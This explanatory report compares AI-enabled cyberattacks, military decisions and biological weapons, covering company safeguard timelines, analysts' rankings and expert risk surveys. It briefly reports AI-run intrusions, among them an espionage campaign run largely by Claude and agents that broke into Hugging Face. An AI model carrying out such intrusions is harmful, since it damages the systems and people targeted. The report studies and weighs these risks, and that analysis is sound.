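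Laboratory work remains the main obstacle to a biological attack, and a failed attempt can waste months and attract the police. Few groups want to kill so many people indiscriminately, partly because an epidemic could reach their own supporters. These are good reasons to expect a cyber incident sooner, but much weaker reasons to delay biological defences, because vaccines and disease monitoring have to be ready before an outbreak.

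| | Cyberattack | Military decision | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to attempt it | Thousands of criminals and spies | Governments; nine have nuclear weapons | Few states and groups |
| What AI would add | Skill and labour | A changed belief or choice | Knowledge, but not materials |
| Opportunities | Constant | Mostly during wars and crises | Rare |
| Public record | Many AI-run intrusions, no known mass deaths | AI-assisted strikes, no nuclear use | No known AI-assisted epidemic |
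| Usual limit on damage | Backups, repairs and manual control | Leaders' restraint and advisers' checks | Detection, treatment and vaccines |
| Worst outcome | Long outages and very large losses | Hundreds of millions of deaths | Millions of deaths or more |

### Why developers prepared for biology first

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company had applied its stronger safeguards for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The safeguards were meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to stop sophisticated criminals from stealing the model. Anthropic had not determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. It acted early partly to test and improve them before they became necessary.

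On 17 July 2025, OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent the company's first "High" rating for biological and chemical risk, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. OpenAI called this a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In November it rated a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below "High" for cybersecurity but expected models to reach that rating soon.

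OpenAI gave its first "High" cyber rating to GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, less than seven months after its first "High" biological rating. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI was not certain that the model had the dangerous abilities, but could no longer rule them out.

In April 2026, about eleven months after introducing its first strong biological safeguards, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4.7, which automatically blocks high-risk cyber requests. ITPro reports that the company had also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking skills during training. Anthropic wanted to learn from this weaker model before releasing models like Mythos more widely, according to Quartz (2026). In June it released Claude Fable 5, which hands sensitive requests in both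 cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5*.

This order is good evidence of what the companies wanted to guard against first, but only weak evidence that biological harm is closer. A model meets OpenAI's biological threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice, and its cyber threshold if it removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale. A model could therefore meet the biological threshold while still being far from causing an epidemic.

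Cyber safeguards also obstruct more legitimate work than biological safeguards do. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but every software company needs to find flaws in its own code. OpenAI wanted to hinder attackers while keeping the same abilities easily available to defenders.

Misuse has not followed the order of the safeguards. In November 2025, three months before OpenAI's first "High" cyber rating, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign run largely by Claude. There is still no known biological equivalent. None of these safeguards was designed to prevent a model from giving a commander bad advice, so their order doesn't indicate when military harm might come.

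### How analysts rank the dangers

In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about", because of its destructive potential and the difficulty of defence. In June he put cyber risks first in time, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they had arrived, that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind.

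The two rankings are compatible because the January one orders risks by severity and the June one by timing. Amodei adds in a footnote to the June essay that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and a catastrophe could be far worse. In the essay, he proposes compulsory testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He discusses autonomous weapons separately, so his sequence does not rank military harm against the other risks.

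The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours also puts biological weapons first in *Catastrophic AI misuse*. It considers cyberattacks unlikely to threaten humanity's existence by themselves, but thinks they could do so indirectly, for instance by triggering a nuclear launch or giving a group information it needs for a biological weapon. It is unsure whether AI will substantially increase the risk of war in the short term. A cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would still rank low compared with human extinction.

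The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), whose leaders include Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, rates the urgency of risks separately from their potential consequences. It rates crime and other misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems now. Catastrophic risks could be far worse, but the conditions that would trigger them are poorly understood.

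The report relies partly on a count of media reports of AI incidents and hazards, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025. Such counts give more weight to frequent, visible harms, because a catastrophe that has not happened adds nothing to them. The report also excludes military uses, so readers cannot conclude that its contributors consider cyberattacks more urgent than nuclear escalation.

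*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists biological weapons, financial meltdowns, cyberattacks and accidental military exchanges without ranking them. It defines a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged, so a financial crash could qualify without killing anyone. Its main prediction is that China is an especially likely place for a catastrophe to start, because of the government's record in crises and its censorship of accidents. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company. The report also found no obvious sign that the AI of the time had significantly changed catastrophic risk in any one field, a finding that is now out of date for cyberattacks.

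### What the surveys measure

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks" within five years at 21% on average (95% confidence interval 15% to 28%) if organisations added no new AI safeguards, and at 12% if they added practical, cost-effective ones. Of the experts, 26.8% named this category among their top three concerns, more than named any other.

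The category combines malware with autonomous, biological and nuclear weapons, so the 21% figure doesn't show which would come first. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the category ranked high partly because AI is particularly well suited to coding, but the survey has no separate figure for cyberattacks. The survey defines a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and no event on Johansmeyer's list has caused losses that large.

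Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI. Most of the experts' probabilities also covered only the subjects they knew, where their concern may be highest. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of forecasters about AI-driven events that cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The panel most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, and deliberate weaponisation of AI was in a lower group with transport accidents. This only partly supports the view that a cyberattack would come first, because AI errors in infrastructure are not misuse.

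The estimates are different for a much higher threshold. The same institute's median expert put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. A cyberattack that passes the 50-death threshold would still fall far short of this one, while an epidemic or a nuclear war might reach it.

Survey questions about "concern" are even harder to interpret. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 86% had that level of concern about the spread of false information. Respondents may have thought false information was more likely, worse, or both, and the results don't show which.

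A more useful survey would ask the same people separately about cyberattacks, military decisions and biological weapons, using the same threshold, deadline and rule on whether accidents count. It would also ask for the expected number of deaths from each, because the danger least likely to come first may still deserve the most preparation.
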